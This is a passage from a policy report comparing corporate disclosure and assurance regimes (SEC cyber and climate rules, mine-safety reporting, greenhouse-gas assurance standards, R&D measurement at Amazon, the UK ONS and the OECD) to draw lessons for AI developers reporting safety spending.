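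Many of the filings gave few details. BreachRx, which sells incident-response software, reviewed 71 filings from 47 companies and found only vague, standard language in 52 percent of them, according to Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024). BreachRx benefits if companies think they need help, but Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) also found that companies reported quickly and gave few details. Later filings may be better, since Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that recent ones included more about the affected systems and data, particularly under Item 1.05.

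The new item also captures only a minority of the incidents that companies disclose. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) classified filings by their content instead of their item number and identified 309 that reported cybersecurity incidents. Only 48 used Item 1.05, partly because the item did not exist when some of them were filed. Even after the rule took effect, companies disclosed about two thirds of incidents under other items, mainly Item 8.01.

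Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, tested the annual descriptions more systematically, using software to analyse the text of 3,440 of them from 2024, the first year in which the requirement fully applied. The University of Vaasa reports that the descriptions varied in quality and that share prices hardly reacted to them. Investors may have learned nothing new, or what they learned may not have changed their view of a company's value. The result doesn't support the idea that the descriptions filled an important gap in what investors knew.

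The evidence for faster reporting is somewhat better. Debevoise found that companies using Item 1.05 filed a median of 4.5 business days after detecting an incident, although it gives no comparable figure from before the rule. The rule has given investors an obvious place to look and a deadline that companies appear to take seriously, but the evidence that it has made disclosures more informative is much weaker.

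### Pressure for repeal

Banks have led the campaign against the rule. In May 2025 five financial trade associations filed a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* with the SEC, asking it to repeal Item 1.05 and the equivalent requirement for foreign companies. One of their concerns was that criminals could use the duty to report to threaten companies. In November 2023, a month before the item took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not disclosed the gang's attack on it.

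In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K and asked for ways to focus its requirements on material information (Atkins 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Five associations replied in April that the SEC should repeal both cybersecurity items, or narrow them and give companies legal protection for forward-looking statements. According to the law blog Free Writings (2026), they objected that no other risk has its own prescriptive disclosure requirement.

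That objection applies more strongly to the annual description than to Item 1.05. A company can describe how it handles cyber risk alongside its other risks, but an attack is an event, and Form 8-K already has separate items for events such as the departure of a chief executive. Mark Uyeda, a commissioner who voted against the rule in 2023, has suggested simplifying Item 106, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

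Both items apparently remained in force in late 2026. The SEC had begun rewriting other parts of Regulation S-K, and on November 13 it proposed cutting back disclosures on executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). It had announced no similar proposal for cybersecurity.

### The climate rule that never took effect

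The SEC adopted its climate rule in March 2024, also by three votes to two. It would have required companies to describe their climate risks and how they managed them, and to report the effects of severe weather in their financial statements. Larger companies would also have had to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, if material. The SEC had proposed to include Scope 3 emissions but dropped them after objections.

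Opponents sued at once, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took on nine consolidated cases. The SEC suspended the rule on April 4, 2024, while the court considered them. On March 27, 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). It did not withdraw the rule, and that September the court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence.

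The SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule on May 29, 2026. Its first argument is that the rule is "a dramatic overreach" of its legal authority, as Ballotpedia's *SEC formally proposes rescinding Biden-era climate disclosure rule* (2026) reports. In 2024, its majority had relied on laws that let it require information to protect investors. The SEC now says those laws do not let it require such detailed climate information from nearly every public company.

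The SEC's second argument is that the rule is bad policy even if it is lawful. In its press release, the SEC (2026) called the requirements overly burdensome and costly, and Atkins said that disclosure rules should not in practice dictate how companies behave. Supporters of the rescission cite an estimate that it would save companies more than $7.9 billion, according to West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*. The rule never took effect, so most of that saving is on future costs.

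Public pension managers told the SEC that the climate disclosure rule would provide valuable information that investors cannot always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). According to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*, investor advocates also question whether the reversal is legal, so the SEC could be sued for withdrawing the rule, as it was for adopting it.

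The pension managers' argument answers the SEC on whether the information is useful, but it doesn't settle whether Congress gave the SEC the power to require it. The comment period closed on August 3, 2026, and the SEC had apparently not taken a final vote by early December. Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) points out that the decision will have little immediate effect on companies' SEC filings. The general rules still require companies to disclose material climate risks, roughly as they did for cybersecurity risks after the 2011 guidance.

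### Why one rule operated and the other did not

The SEC proposed both rules under chair Gary Gensler in March 2022 and adopted each by a one-vote margin. Three differences between them probably explain most of what followed.

The cybersecurity rule required much less of companies than the climate rule. A company that suffers no material attack files nothing under Item 1.05, and it can write its annual description from what its security staff already know. The climate rule would have required many companies to build systems for measuring emissions and, in some cases, to pay for outside checks, so companies had a much stronger financial reason to challenge it in court.

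The cybersecurity rule was also easier to defend legally. Item 1.05 applies only after a company has decided that shareholders would consider an incident important, so it is hard to argue that the information is irrelevant to investors. The climate rule also applied materiality tests to emissions and many other items, but not to all of them. For example, it would have required companies to disclose severe-weather costs that reached 1 percent of pre-tax income, whether or not they judged those costs material. Many people also wanted the emissions figures for reasons unrelated to investment, which helped opponents portray the rule as environmental policy.

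Timing made these differences more important. Most companies had to start reporting cyber incidents less than five months after the SEC adopted the rule. The first climate reports would have covered 2025, so a new administration would have had time to intervene even without a lawsuit. By the time Atkins opened his review, companies had been filing cybersecurity reports for two years and had paid to set up the necessary procedures.

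The comparison suggests that a rule requiring companies to report material AI incidents would be easier to establish than one requiring them to break down their safety spending. A spending rule would have the same weaknesses as the climate rule, since it would require new measurements, probably need outside checks, and interest many people who own no shares. But the features that protected the cybersecurity rule also limit its value, because companies decide what is material and publish no figures that investors can readily compare.

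### When mine-safety records moved into financial reports

US mining companies must publish much more specific information. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress responded in that year's financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, by requiring SEC-registered mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records include citations from government inspectors for safety violations. Owners must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an order about an imminent danger.

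The mine-safety regulator already published these records on its website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could therefore study the effect of making public information more prominent, as Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* explains. They compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with mines whose owners were not. Inspectors visited both groups, but only the SEC-registered owners had to report these records to shareholders.

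The working paper covered 151 registered owners. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that citations per inspection hour at these owners' mines fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, relative to other mines. But the owners' mines also produced less per worker.

Share prices and mutual fund holdings suggested that investors had become more aware of safety problems. This is surprising because fund managers could already have looked up the same records. Investors may not have thought to check a mine-safety website, or company managers may have expected more trouble from shareholders once the figures appeared in the company's own reports.

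The explosion happened at a mine owned by a listed company, Massey Energy, so politicians and journalists may have put more pressure on listed owners afterwards. In that case, some of the improvement would have happened without the disclosures. Mines also report their own injuries, so underreporting could explain part of the fall. But citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar proportion.

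The result is consistent with the British study of carbon reporting, in which companies reduced emissions that regulators had already recorded. It contrasts with the weak response to the cybersecurity descriptions, in which companies give their own accounts of how they manage cyber risk. Mine owners instead had to publish counts that inspectors had produced under common definitions. Congress had also specifically ordered the mine disclosures, so nobody could plausibly argue that the SEC lacked authority to require them.

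An AI developer could already disclose its safety spending in its annual report, and shareholders would probably notice. But the developer could raise the figure by relabelling other projects as safety work, whereas a mine owner who wanted fewer citations had to satisfy an inspector.

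## 2012 to 2026: how sustainability reports came to be checked

Government inspectors produced the records that US mine owners had to publish, but they don't check most of the figures in a sustainability report. A company that wants readers to trust its emissions figure usually hires an accountant, engineer or consultant to examine it and sign a conclusion.

In March 2012, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide, approved a standard for checking greenhouse gas statements, according to its *Assurance greenhouse gas statement*. National bodies then issued the standard to their members, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did with *ISAE 3410, Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2012). The standard took effect for periods ending on or after September 30, 2013.

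### From the criteria to the conclusion

The practitioner first decides whether anyone can usefully check the figure. Under ISAE 3410, the company needs criteria that cover how it draws its organisational boundary, which gases it counts and how it calculates its emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol can supply these. The practitioner also considers whether the company has left out anything important. For example, a steelmaker could publish an accurate figure for its offices that would be of little use because it left out the furnaces.

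The practitioner then sets a materiality threshold, which here means the size of error that would matter to readers. Suppose a company reports 100,000 tonnes and the practitioner sets the threshold at 5,000. The company omitted its delivery vans, which emit 2,000 tonnes, and used an outdated conversion factor for natural gas, which understates emissions by another 3,500. Neither error is material alone, but together they come to 5,500 tonnes. The practitioner asks the company to correct them and, if it refuses, can't give the figure a clean conclusion. Because small errors can add up, practitioners use a lower threshold when they plan their detailed tests.

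They concentrate those tests where errors are most likely. Spreadsheets that anyone can edit and one-off events such as large leaks are riskier than automatic meters. If a meter on a gas flare overloads and an employee types in an estimate instead, practitioners will want to know where the estimate came from. They also have to consider whether managers have a motive to understate emissions.

The tests are often mundane. A practitioner might compare electricity use with suppliers' invoices, read the odometers on company vehicles, dip a measuring rod into an oil tank, look up conversion factors in government publications or ask a travel agent to confirm employees' flights. The practitioner also repeats some of the company's calculations, usually for a sample of sites or records.

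Chemistry makes emissions figures much easier to check, because burning a given amount of fuel releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide. A practitioner who knows how much gas a factory bought can estimate its emissions without relying on the company's own calculations. Knowing an AI developer's total compute does not similarly let a practitioner estimate the share that went to safety research.

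Before the practitioner signs, managers must state in writing that they have handed over all relevant information and disclosed any fraud they know of. A practitioner who seriously doubts the managers' integrity must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

Even a clean conclusion covers only what the practitioner examined. Some companies subtract offsets, which are payments for emission reductions elsewhere, from their reported emissions. ISAE 3410 suggests wording in which the practitioner confirms that the company bought the offsets but expresses no opinion on whether they reduced emissions. Assurance of a developer's safety budget would similarly confirm that the company spent the money, but not that any model became safer.

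### Two levels of confidence

Practitioners offer limited or reasonable assurance, and the work behind the two differs considerably.

| Matter | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Ask staff how they work | Examine their design and confirm that staff use them |
| Measuring equipment | Ask how often the company calibrates it | Examine the calibration records or test the equipment |
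| Coal | Review the company's laboratory results | Analyse the coal independently |
| An unexpected change in the figures | Ask for an explanation and consider whether to do more | Ask for an explanation and obtain evidence for it |
| Estimates | Check that the method is suitable and consistent | Also test the data or controls behind the estimate, or produce a separate one |
| Conclusion | Nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the figure breaks the criteria | In the practitioner's opinion, the figure follows the criteria in all material respects |

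The rows on equipment and coal are examples in ISAE 3410 rather than fixed rules, and practitioners have a lot of discretion over which tests to run.

A limited conclusion can be true only because the practitioner didn't look very hard. Suppose a gas meter has been reading 10 percent low since the spring. A practitioner who asks about calibration may hear that the company does it every January and be satisfied, while one who tests the meter will find the fault.

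The IAASB tried to make this visible to readers. A limited assurance report must state that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance report, and it normally describes the practitioner's procedures in more detail. Practitioners giving limited assurance must still investigate signs of a material error, such as a furnace missing from the company's list, and do enough extra work to find out whether the figure is materially wrong.

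### One standard for the whole report

ISAE 3410 covers only greenhouse gases, but companies now report on many other subjects. In November 2024 the IAASB issued a broader standard, ISSA 5000. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), it applies to assurance on any sustainability information, whether or not a law requires the information. It also absorbs ISAE 3410, which the board plans to withdraw once the new standard takes effect.

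According to IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), ISSA 5000 applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. A company whose financial year is the calendar year will therefore come under the standard for 2027 and publish the results in 2028, unless it or its government chooses to start earlier.

A practitioner checking an AI developer's safety spending would use ISSA 5000 if the figure counted as sustainability information. Otherwise they would use ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for checking information outside the financial statements. Both set out how to check a figure against criteria, but neither defines safety spending.

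### Who obtains assurance, and from whom

Most large companies now pay for some assurance. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accounting bodies examine about 1,400 of the largest companies in 22 jurisdictions each year. *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (Morrison 2026) reports that 75 percent of those that published sustainability information for 2024 had obtained assurance on at least part of it, up from 51 percent for 2019. New legal requirements in Türkiye and India explain much of the latest increase.

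| Reporting year 2024 | All 22 jurisdictions | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with some assurance | 75% | 88% |
| Engagements giving limited assurance | 83% | 99% |
| Engagements by audit firms | 59% | 32% |

The headline figures make assurance look more extensive than it is, because a company counts as having assurance even if the practitioner checked a single number. American companies obtain assurance more often than average, but almost always at the lower level. Their assured information came out an average of 124 days after the audit report on their financial statements, the longest gap in any of the jurisdictions. Investors may therefore have to vote at the annual meeting before the practitioner has finished.

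Who checks sustainability reports varies a lot between countries. IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) notes that companies with sustainability information in their annual reports overwhelmingly have their financial auditor check it. In the United States, where separate sustainability reports are still most common, other firms do about two thirds of the engagements. For 2021, IFAC's *Deep Dive Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023) found that 97 percent of audit firms' engagements gave limited assurance, compared with 58 percent for other providers. The other providers may have worked to different standards, so this difference doesn't show that they were more thorough.

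### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's sustainability reporting directive of 2022 made limited assurance compulsory. The European Commission was to adopt a standard for limited assurance by October 2026 and, if a study found it feasible, one for reasonable assurance by October 2028. The amendments that took effect in March 2026 postponed the deadline for the first standard to July 2027 and dropped the second, according to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*.

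Companies still covered by the directive must therefore obtain limited assurance indefinitely, but the amendments removed most companies from its scope. The largest companies published their first assured reports in 2025, so practitioners will have been signing assurance conclusions for about two years before the EU has its own assurance standard. Until then, they can follow guidelines that Europe's audit regulators issued in 2024.

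California's SB 253 covers US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It was supposed to require limited assurance of Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and a higher level of assurance later, with penalties of up to $500,000 a year, according to SDG News' *KPMG: California Confirms 2026 Start for Climate Disclosure Laws*. The state's air regulator then decided not to require any assurance in the first year, according to Miller Nash's *CARB Adopts Initial Regulations for SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). In June 2026, the regulator also moved the first deadline from August 10 to November 10. Its preliminary proposals would bring back limited assurance in later years, according to Miller Nash's *More Time Now, More Work Later* (2026).

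A federal appeals court narrowed the law on November 9, 2026, the day before the first reports were due. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the majority let California keep requiring Scope 1 and 2 figures but held that compulsory Scope 3 reporting probably violates companies' freedom of speech. The judges reasoned that Scope 3 concerns what other people do and is too remote from a company's own operations. A lower court must now decide whether the rest of the law can remain in force without Scope 3.

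The same judges found a companion law, SB 261, likely unconstitutional because it makes companies publish "subjective ideological assessments" of climate risk. If other courts agree, an American law requiring AI developers to report how much compute they used would probably be easier to defend in court than one requiring them to predict the harm their models might do to society.

### Does checking improve the figures?

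In *Carbon Accounting Quality*, Gipper, Sequeira and Shi (2024) built a model to predict a company's emissions and treated a large gap between predicted and reported emissions as a sign of poor accounting. Companies with assurance had smaller gaps.

Gipper and his colleagues offer two good pieces of evidence that assurance improves emissions figures, rather than careful companies just being more likely to buy it. The improvement appeared only in the scope that the practitioner had checked, whereas a careful company would presumably measure the unchecked scope carefully too. Quality also rose within the same companies after three EU countries made assurance compulsory. Their measure of quality is less convincing, because the model would rate a company with unusually clean factories as inaccurate even if its figures were correct. But they also found that companies with assurance left out less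 and corrected more of their past errors, and these findings depend less on the model.

Berg, Huidobro and Rigobon found in *On the importance of assurance in carbon accounting* that companies with assurance reported a carbon intensity 9.5 percent higher than their peers' and later cut it by 3.3 percent. This pattern would appear if unchecked companies tend to understate their emissions, but also if dirtier companies came under more pressure to hire an assurance practitioner. The 9.5 percent is therefore probably an upper estimate of the understatement.

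In 2015 Givaudan, a Swiss maker of flavours and fragrances, corrected its energy and carbon dioxide figures for 2014, which had already been public for some time. The company credited the accounting firm EY's assurance work with finding the errors, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Sustainability assurance link to reporting quality*.

Assured figures can be wrong too. *Abominable greenhouse gas bookkeeping casts serious doubts on climate intentions* (2023) found errors and inconsistencies in how oil and gas companies broke down their emissions. Companies with assurance, even of a higher quality, did not produce convincingly better breakdowns. The assurance practitioners may have concentrated on the totals, in which case readers of their reports would have trusted details that nobody had tested.

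Assurance seems to be weakest when a company wants to mislead. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) followed companies through 480 climate controversies between 2012 and 2021 and compared their reported emissions with a model's estimates. The companies underreported in the four years after a controversy, particularly if they had more discretion over their reporting or faced a stronger backlash. They also bought more assurance in those years, quite possibly more for the assurer's signature than for its scrutiny, but this did not by itself reduce the underreporting.

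These findings are compatible. A practitioner who compares invoices with a spreadsheet will catch an honest mistake, but is much less likely to notice that managers have chosen every estimate in the company's favour, because each one may be defensible. It would be just as hard to catch an AI developer relabelling other work as safety work.

### When the company pays the practitioner

The company usually chooses the practitioner and pays the fee. Where assurance is voluntary, it also decides which figures the practitioner examines. A strict practitioner may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The people who rely on the conclusion have no say in who is appointed.

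ISAE 3410 relies on the accounting profession's code of ethics to protect practitioners' independence. Under the code, practitioners identify threats to that independence and then find safeguards. Threats include depending too heavily on a client's fees, checking emissions figures that the firm helped to calculate, and working with the same managers for years. The code treats payment by the client as normal, and only excessive dependence on it counts as a threat.

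Accountants say that these rules make them the best people for the job. Susan Coffey, who runs public accounting at one of the bodies behind the annual survey, told IFAC that auditors had earned trust through certification and robust rules on independence. Her profession is competing for the work. An engineer may know far more about a blast furnace than an accountant does, but an engineering firm that also sells advice on cutting emissions has its own conflict of interest. A financial auditor knows the company's records well but earns a second fee from the same client.

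Assurance still has some value when the company pays for it, because practitioners do find errors, including ones that embarrass their clients. Gipper, Sequeira and Shi also found a stronger link between assurance and quality when the assurance was more thorough, which suggests that part of the problem is shallow work rather than timid practitioners. But these causes are hard to separate, since the client that pays the fee also chooses the cheaper, less thorough level of assurance. A regulator could appoint the practitioner and bill the company. That would weaken the incentive to please managers, though the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

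### What a practitioner needs first

Emissions accounting had written criteria for more than a decade before the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) approved a standard for checking emissions reports. An AI developer could write and publish its own definition of safety work, then hire an assurance practitioner to check its spending against that definition. If the practitioner accepted the definition as suitable, a clean conclusion would mean only that the developer had followed its own definition.

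The company must also keep records as the work happens. It will have fuel invoices anyway because it has to pay them, but few businesses need to know how engineers divide their time between safety and capabilities. A developer would have to start recording that before the year began, as a company should if it expects a tax audit of its research claims. ISAE 3410 warns that in rare cases a company's controls are so poor that a practitioner can't obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Practitioners also need to keep records of their own tests, so that if a conclusion proves wrong, others can examine how they reached it.

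Training is harder to arrange quickly. The partner who signs an emissions conclusion must be competent in both assurance and emissions measurement, and the team often includes engineers or environmental scientists. A team checking AI safety spending would need people who could judge an experiment's purpose from its description. Many such people work for AI developers or for the few organisations that already assess those developers independently.

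Someone must also face consequences if the figure is wrong. California can fine companies that break its reporting law, and the SEC has fined companies for misleading investors about cyberattacks. Practitioners sign their reports and risk their reputations, and in some countries they can also lose their licences or be sued. These threats would have little effect on reports of AI safety spending until the criteria exist, because a court can't easily find a figure false if nobody has agreed what it should include.

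## 2016 to 2025: software, tax relief and machine learning test the definition of research

Accountants and statisticians agreed decades ago on what counts as R&D, so anyone can check a reported figure against those criteria. But a company may still decline to produce the figure. In a letter to the SEC, Amazon (2018) wrote that any line between research and its other development costs would be "imprecise and inconsistent with our approach to innovation".

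*Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (OECD, 2025) places this correspondence in 2016, but the letter is dated February 16, 2018. It answers questions about Amazon's annual report for the 2016 financial year, which probably explains the mistake.

### What the SEC asked Amazon

A US accounting rule from 1974 requires companies to disclose how much R&D they charge as an expense each year. It covers work to create a new product or process or significantly improve an existing one, but not routine alterations, even if they are improvements. Amazon instead reported a broader category called "technology and content", which included engineers' pay, servers and the cost of displaying products on its websites.

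That category came to $22.6 billion in 2017. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Doesn't Believe in Research and Development Spending*, almost everyone who tracked corporate R&D treated the whole amount as research, which put Amazon first in the world by several billion dollars.

In September 2017 William Thompson, an accounting branch chief at the SEC, asked Amazon for its R&D total. In its October reply, Amazon (2017) said its teams built new skills for Alexa, its voice assistant, while maintaining the old ones, and the two were hard to separate. It also offered to reword its annual report, where it had told investors that technology costs consisted "principally of research and development activities". It proposed to say only that technology and content costs included the pay of employees involved in R&D, along with several other things.

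Thompson asked again in November. In December, Amazon (2017) answered that it did not manage its business by separating research from routine improvement. It argued that the accounting rule was written for planned projects with specific objectives, and that Amazon's staff did not work that way. In January the SEC staff asked whether Amazon could estimate the figure and asked it to say so publicly if it could not.

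In the February letter, Amazon also said that an R&D figure would mislead investors by leaving out most of what it spent on innovation. It had spent less on designing Alexa than on refining it after launch. It said investors weren't interested, since they had asked about R&D only once in three years of earnings calls. It declined even to explain in its filings why it omitted the figure. Thompson (2018) closed the review on March 9 without requiring a figure, and reminded Amazon that it was responsible for the adequacy of its disclosures.

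Amazon was right that the line is imprecise, but so are many accounting estimates, such as how long a building will last. Its claim that investors weren't interested is weaker. The one analyst who asked wanted to know whether R&D at Amazon's cloud business would keep growing as fast as revenue, and an R&D figure would have helped answer that. Amazon's argument that the figure could mislead investors is stronger, because a narrow figure would have hidden a lot of useful work. Amazon could have met that concern by publishing a narrow figure and a broader one, much as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol requires two figures for purchased electricity.

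Amazon is more willing to discuss its R&D when the subject is tax. The OECD notes that the company's published accounts include unclaimed R&D tax credits. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren about tax deductions, Amazon (2025) said it was one of the largest spenders on R&D, at tens of billions of dollars a year. This suggests that the company has some way to separate R&D from its other spending when it has a reason to. But tax law has its own definition of research, so this doesn't prove that Amazon could have provided the figure the SEC wanted.

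### Why software is harder to divide

A pump maker's R&D ends when the design passes its tests, and most later spending goes on manufacturing. A software company often releases a product early, watches how customers use it and keeps changing it for years, with the same engineers inventing new features and fixing old ones.

The OECD's experts point out that a failure doesn't destroy the code. A programmer can repair a faulty program and run it again within minutes, whereas a prototype aircraft that crashes is lost. Software development therefore runs in repeated cycles, and there may be no moment when experiments stop and improvement begins. Programmers also build new software largely out of existing code, which makes it harder to say how much of the result is new.

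Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on ten speech recognition engineers. In a typical week they try an untested method, fix some bugs and add a language by a method they know will work. Only the first task is R&D. If nobody records time by task, one manager might honestly estimate that R&D takes 30 percent of their time and another 50 percent, so the company could report either $600,000 or $1 million.

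The word "development" also causes confusion, because programmers use it for nearly everything they do, while experimental development, the D in R&D, must produce new knowledge. Companies answering the US survey of business R&D must exclude routine debugging, new functions for existing programs and new software built by known methods.

These judgements affect large sums. American businesses spent $634 billion on R&D in 2021, nearly 43 percent of it on software products or software inside other products. If companies had wrongly included a tenth of that software spending, the national figure would have been about $27 billion too high. The OECD worries that more companies may be unwilling to separate R&D from other technical work and may report it all as research. It can't tell how common this is, because statistical offices keep individual replies confidential.

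### The small firms missing from Britain's figures

A survey can also go wrong by missing companies that do research. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveyed about 5,400 businesses a year and scaled up their answers to estimate all business R&D. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), added up the spending on which companies claimed R&D tax relief. For 2020 the ONS estimate was £26.9 billion, while HMRC's total for the 2020–21 financial year was £11.2 billion higher. In most countries the survey figure is higher than the tax figure.

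ONS (2022) traced much of the gap to the list from which it drew its sample. A business got onto the list by reporting R&D in another survey. Those surveys went to every business with at least 250 employees but only to a random sample of smaller ones. A biotechnology firm with ten employees might never have received one, and the ONS estimate would then have left out its research.

The method dated from the 1980s and had worked well enough when large companies did most of the research. But spending claimed under the tax relief scheme for small and medium-sized companies rose from £6.5 billion in 2015–16 to £15.7 billion in 2020–21. The ONS list represented about 40,000 businesses in Great Britain, while about 84,600 companies across the UK claimed relief.

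Statisticians then matched the two sets of records. Companies in both sets had reported similar amounts in each, so different readings of the definition were probably not the main problem. Many of the companies that had claimed relief but were missing from the list were small firms that the ONS had never included in a survey.

The similar amounts are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because a finance department that has already calculated its R&D for a tax claim may copy the number into the survey. The two sources would then agree even if the claim was too high.

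The ONS could not go back and survey the missing firms, so it estimated their spending. Its Annual Business Survey asks businesses whether they do R&D, but not how much they spend on it. Suppose that, for one size of firm and one type of product, the old list represented 100 firms that spent £20 million in total, while the Annual Business Survey implied that 250 such firms existed. The ONS would multiply the £20 million by 2.5 to get £50 million.

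This calculation assumes that the missing firms spend as much on average as the others. The ONS checked the assumption against tax records but did not use them to calculate the increase. It corrected the 2018 figure this way, then applied the growth rates it had already published for 2019 and 2020. Its estimate for 2020 rose 60 percent, to £43.0 billion. The old survey had missed 37 percent of the new total, slightly more than Kleinknecht had suspected an official survey of missing in the 1980s.

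The correction may be too large. OECD (2022) reported that other countries' corrections for small firms had raised their totals by at most 20 to 30 percent. In the United States, firms with up to nine employees accounted for only about 1 percent of business R&D. Most statistical offices try not to scale up R&D spending by the number of firms, because a few companies do most of the research.

The OECD also warned that a company that does only routine programming may say it does R&D, so statisticians should treat an unverified yes in a general survey with caution. The ONS correction relied on such answers. The OECD didn't accuse the ONS of overcorrecting, and the check against tax records supports the correction. But the £43.0 billion figure is better understood as an adjustment for a faulty survey than as a measurement.

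The correction also changed only the estimated level of spending and kept the published growth rates. Those rates were too low if research by small firms was growing faster than research by large ones, as the tax claims suggested.

### A target met by revision

The British government aimed to raise R&D spending to 2.4 percent of GDP, and for years the official figures fell short. *Revising estimates of R&D spend*, by the ONS's chief economist, Fitzner, put the upward revision to business R&D for 2020 at £17.1 billion. Better data on universities added around £4.9 billion. On the new figures, the country spent just under 3 percent of GDP on R&D in 2021.

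Britain had passed its target without doing any extra research. This was a success if ministers wanted to catch up with other countries, because the revised figures put Britain slightly above the OECD average. But if they wanted more research than Britain was already doing, they needed a higher target, since the old one was based on a measure that had missed a large part of the existing research.

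The revision also made it harder to tell whether tax relief works. Economists test this by comparing changes in relief with changes in R&D, and the OECD warns that the result can depend heavily on whether the R&D figures come from surveys or tax claims.

The ONS replaced its temporary correction with a redesigned survey, starting with figures for 2022. The new survey samples from the whole official register of businesses (ONS, *Business enterprise research and development, UK*, 2025). Every year the ONS includes about 800 of the largest R&D performers, which it identifies by combining the 400 largest claimants of tax relief with the 400 businesses that reported the most R&D in the previous survey.

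The ONS has continued to make smaller revisions. In November 2025 it revised its figures for 2022 and 2023 and published a first estimate of £55.6 billion for 2024. A year later it estimated 2025 spending at £57.0 billion, according to Financial News' *UK business R&D rises 4.3% to £57.0bn, with software and London dominant* (2026). Business Quarter's *UK business R&D spending reaches £57bn* (2026) reports that this was £2.3 billion more than the revised figure for 2024, which implies the ONS had cut its 2024 estimate to about £54.7 billion. Software development accounted for £11.5 billion of the 2025 total, about a fifth.

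Total R&D, including universities and government, came to 2.71 percent of GDP in 2024, still above the old target, according to the ONS's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026). But the series now starts in 2022, so readers can't tell from it how much of the improvement since the government set the target came from extra research and how much from better counting.

National accounts treat R&D as investment, so changes in how statisticians measure it also affect GDP. City AM's *UK growth revised up two years late* reports that after the ONS brought tax data on R&D into its growth estimates, it revised the size of the economy at the end of 2023 from 1.9 percent to 2.2 percent above its pre-pandemic peak.

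### What happens when money depends on the label

Tax claims helped the ONS find the firms it had missed, but a company that claims relief has a reason to interpret the definition of R&D too broadly. In 2022 HMRC estimated that error and fraud made up 4.9 percent of the cost of R&D tax relief in 2021–22, or £469 million. The rate was 7.3 percent in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 1.1 percent in the other scheme, which large companies use.

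HMRC's later estimate was much higher. In 2023, after examining a random sample of claims, it estimated that error and fraud had cost £1.13 billion in 2020–21, or 16.7 percent of the relief. The increase may partly reflect the use of random checks, which can expose bad claims that look ordinary on paper.

These estimates are an imperfect measure of how far companies stretch the definition of research, because they combine honest mistakes with deliberate fraud and include errors in the amounts claimed as well as errors about whether the work was research. The definition cannot explain why small companies had a higher rate, since both schemes used the same one. Small companies may have had a higher rate because they received more generous relief or because they often had less experience of applying the rules.

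Companies have little reason to read the instructions for a statistical survey carefully, and few statistical offices have the staff to examine a company's projects one by one. A tax authority, by contrast, can demand records, reject a claim and impose a penalty. Attaching money to a classification gives companies a motive to misuse it, but it also gives the government a motive to check how they use it. HMRC's checks appear to have been inadequate for several years, judging by its figures.

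The ONS's use of tax data also risks letting false claims distort its statistics. The ONS limits this risk in its survey by using claims only to decide which large companies to include, then asking those companies directly about their spending. When statisticians use the claimed amounts themselves, as in national accounts, they have to remove false claims to avoid counting them as investment.

### The OECD's rules for software

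Software had become one of the main subjects, if not the main one, on which people asked the OECD to clarify the Frascati Manual. In February 2025 the OECD released a draft annex on software for public comment. It published the final version, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*, that June as complementary guidance to the manual instead of an annex. The guidance covers machine learning projects, which the draft discusses stage by stage.

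The OECD did not change the definition of R&D. A software project still has to meet the manual's five criteria, and its completion must depend on a scientific or technological advance. Doubt about whether customers will buy the product doesn't satisfy the uncertainty criterion.

Ordinary programming can still count as R&D if it supports a research project. In the draft, the OECD tells companies to check that the wider project is R&D, that the project needs the software and that the software has no other use. For example, a drug company may count a simple program that records the results of its experiments. If it also sells the program to other laboratories, it should divide the cost and count only the part that serves its research.

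This approach avoids the primary-objective test's jump from counting everything to counting nothing, but someone has to estimate the shares. Amazon told the SEC that any method of estimating them would require very subjective judgements.

### Machine learning, stage by stage

The OECD's experts borrowed their list of stages from an industry standard for machine learning projects.

| Stage | What can count as R&D | What stays out |
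|---|---|---|
| Planning | Working out whether machine learning can solve a technical problem, and what is uncertain | Legal questions |
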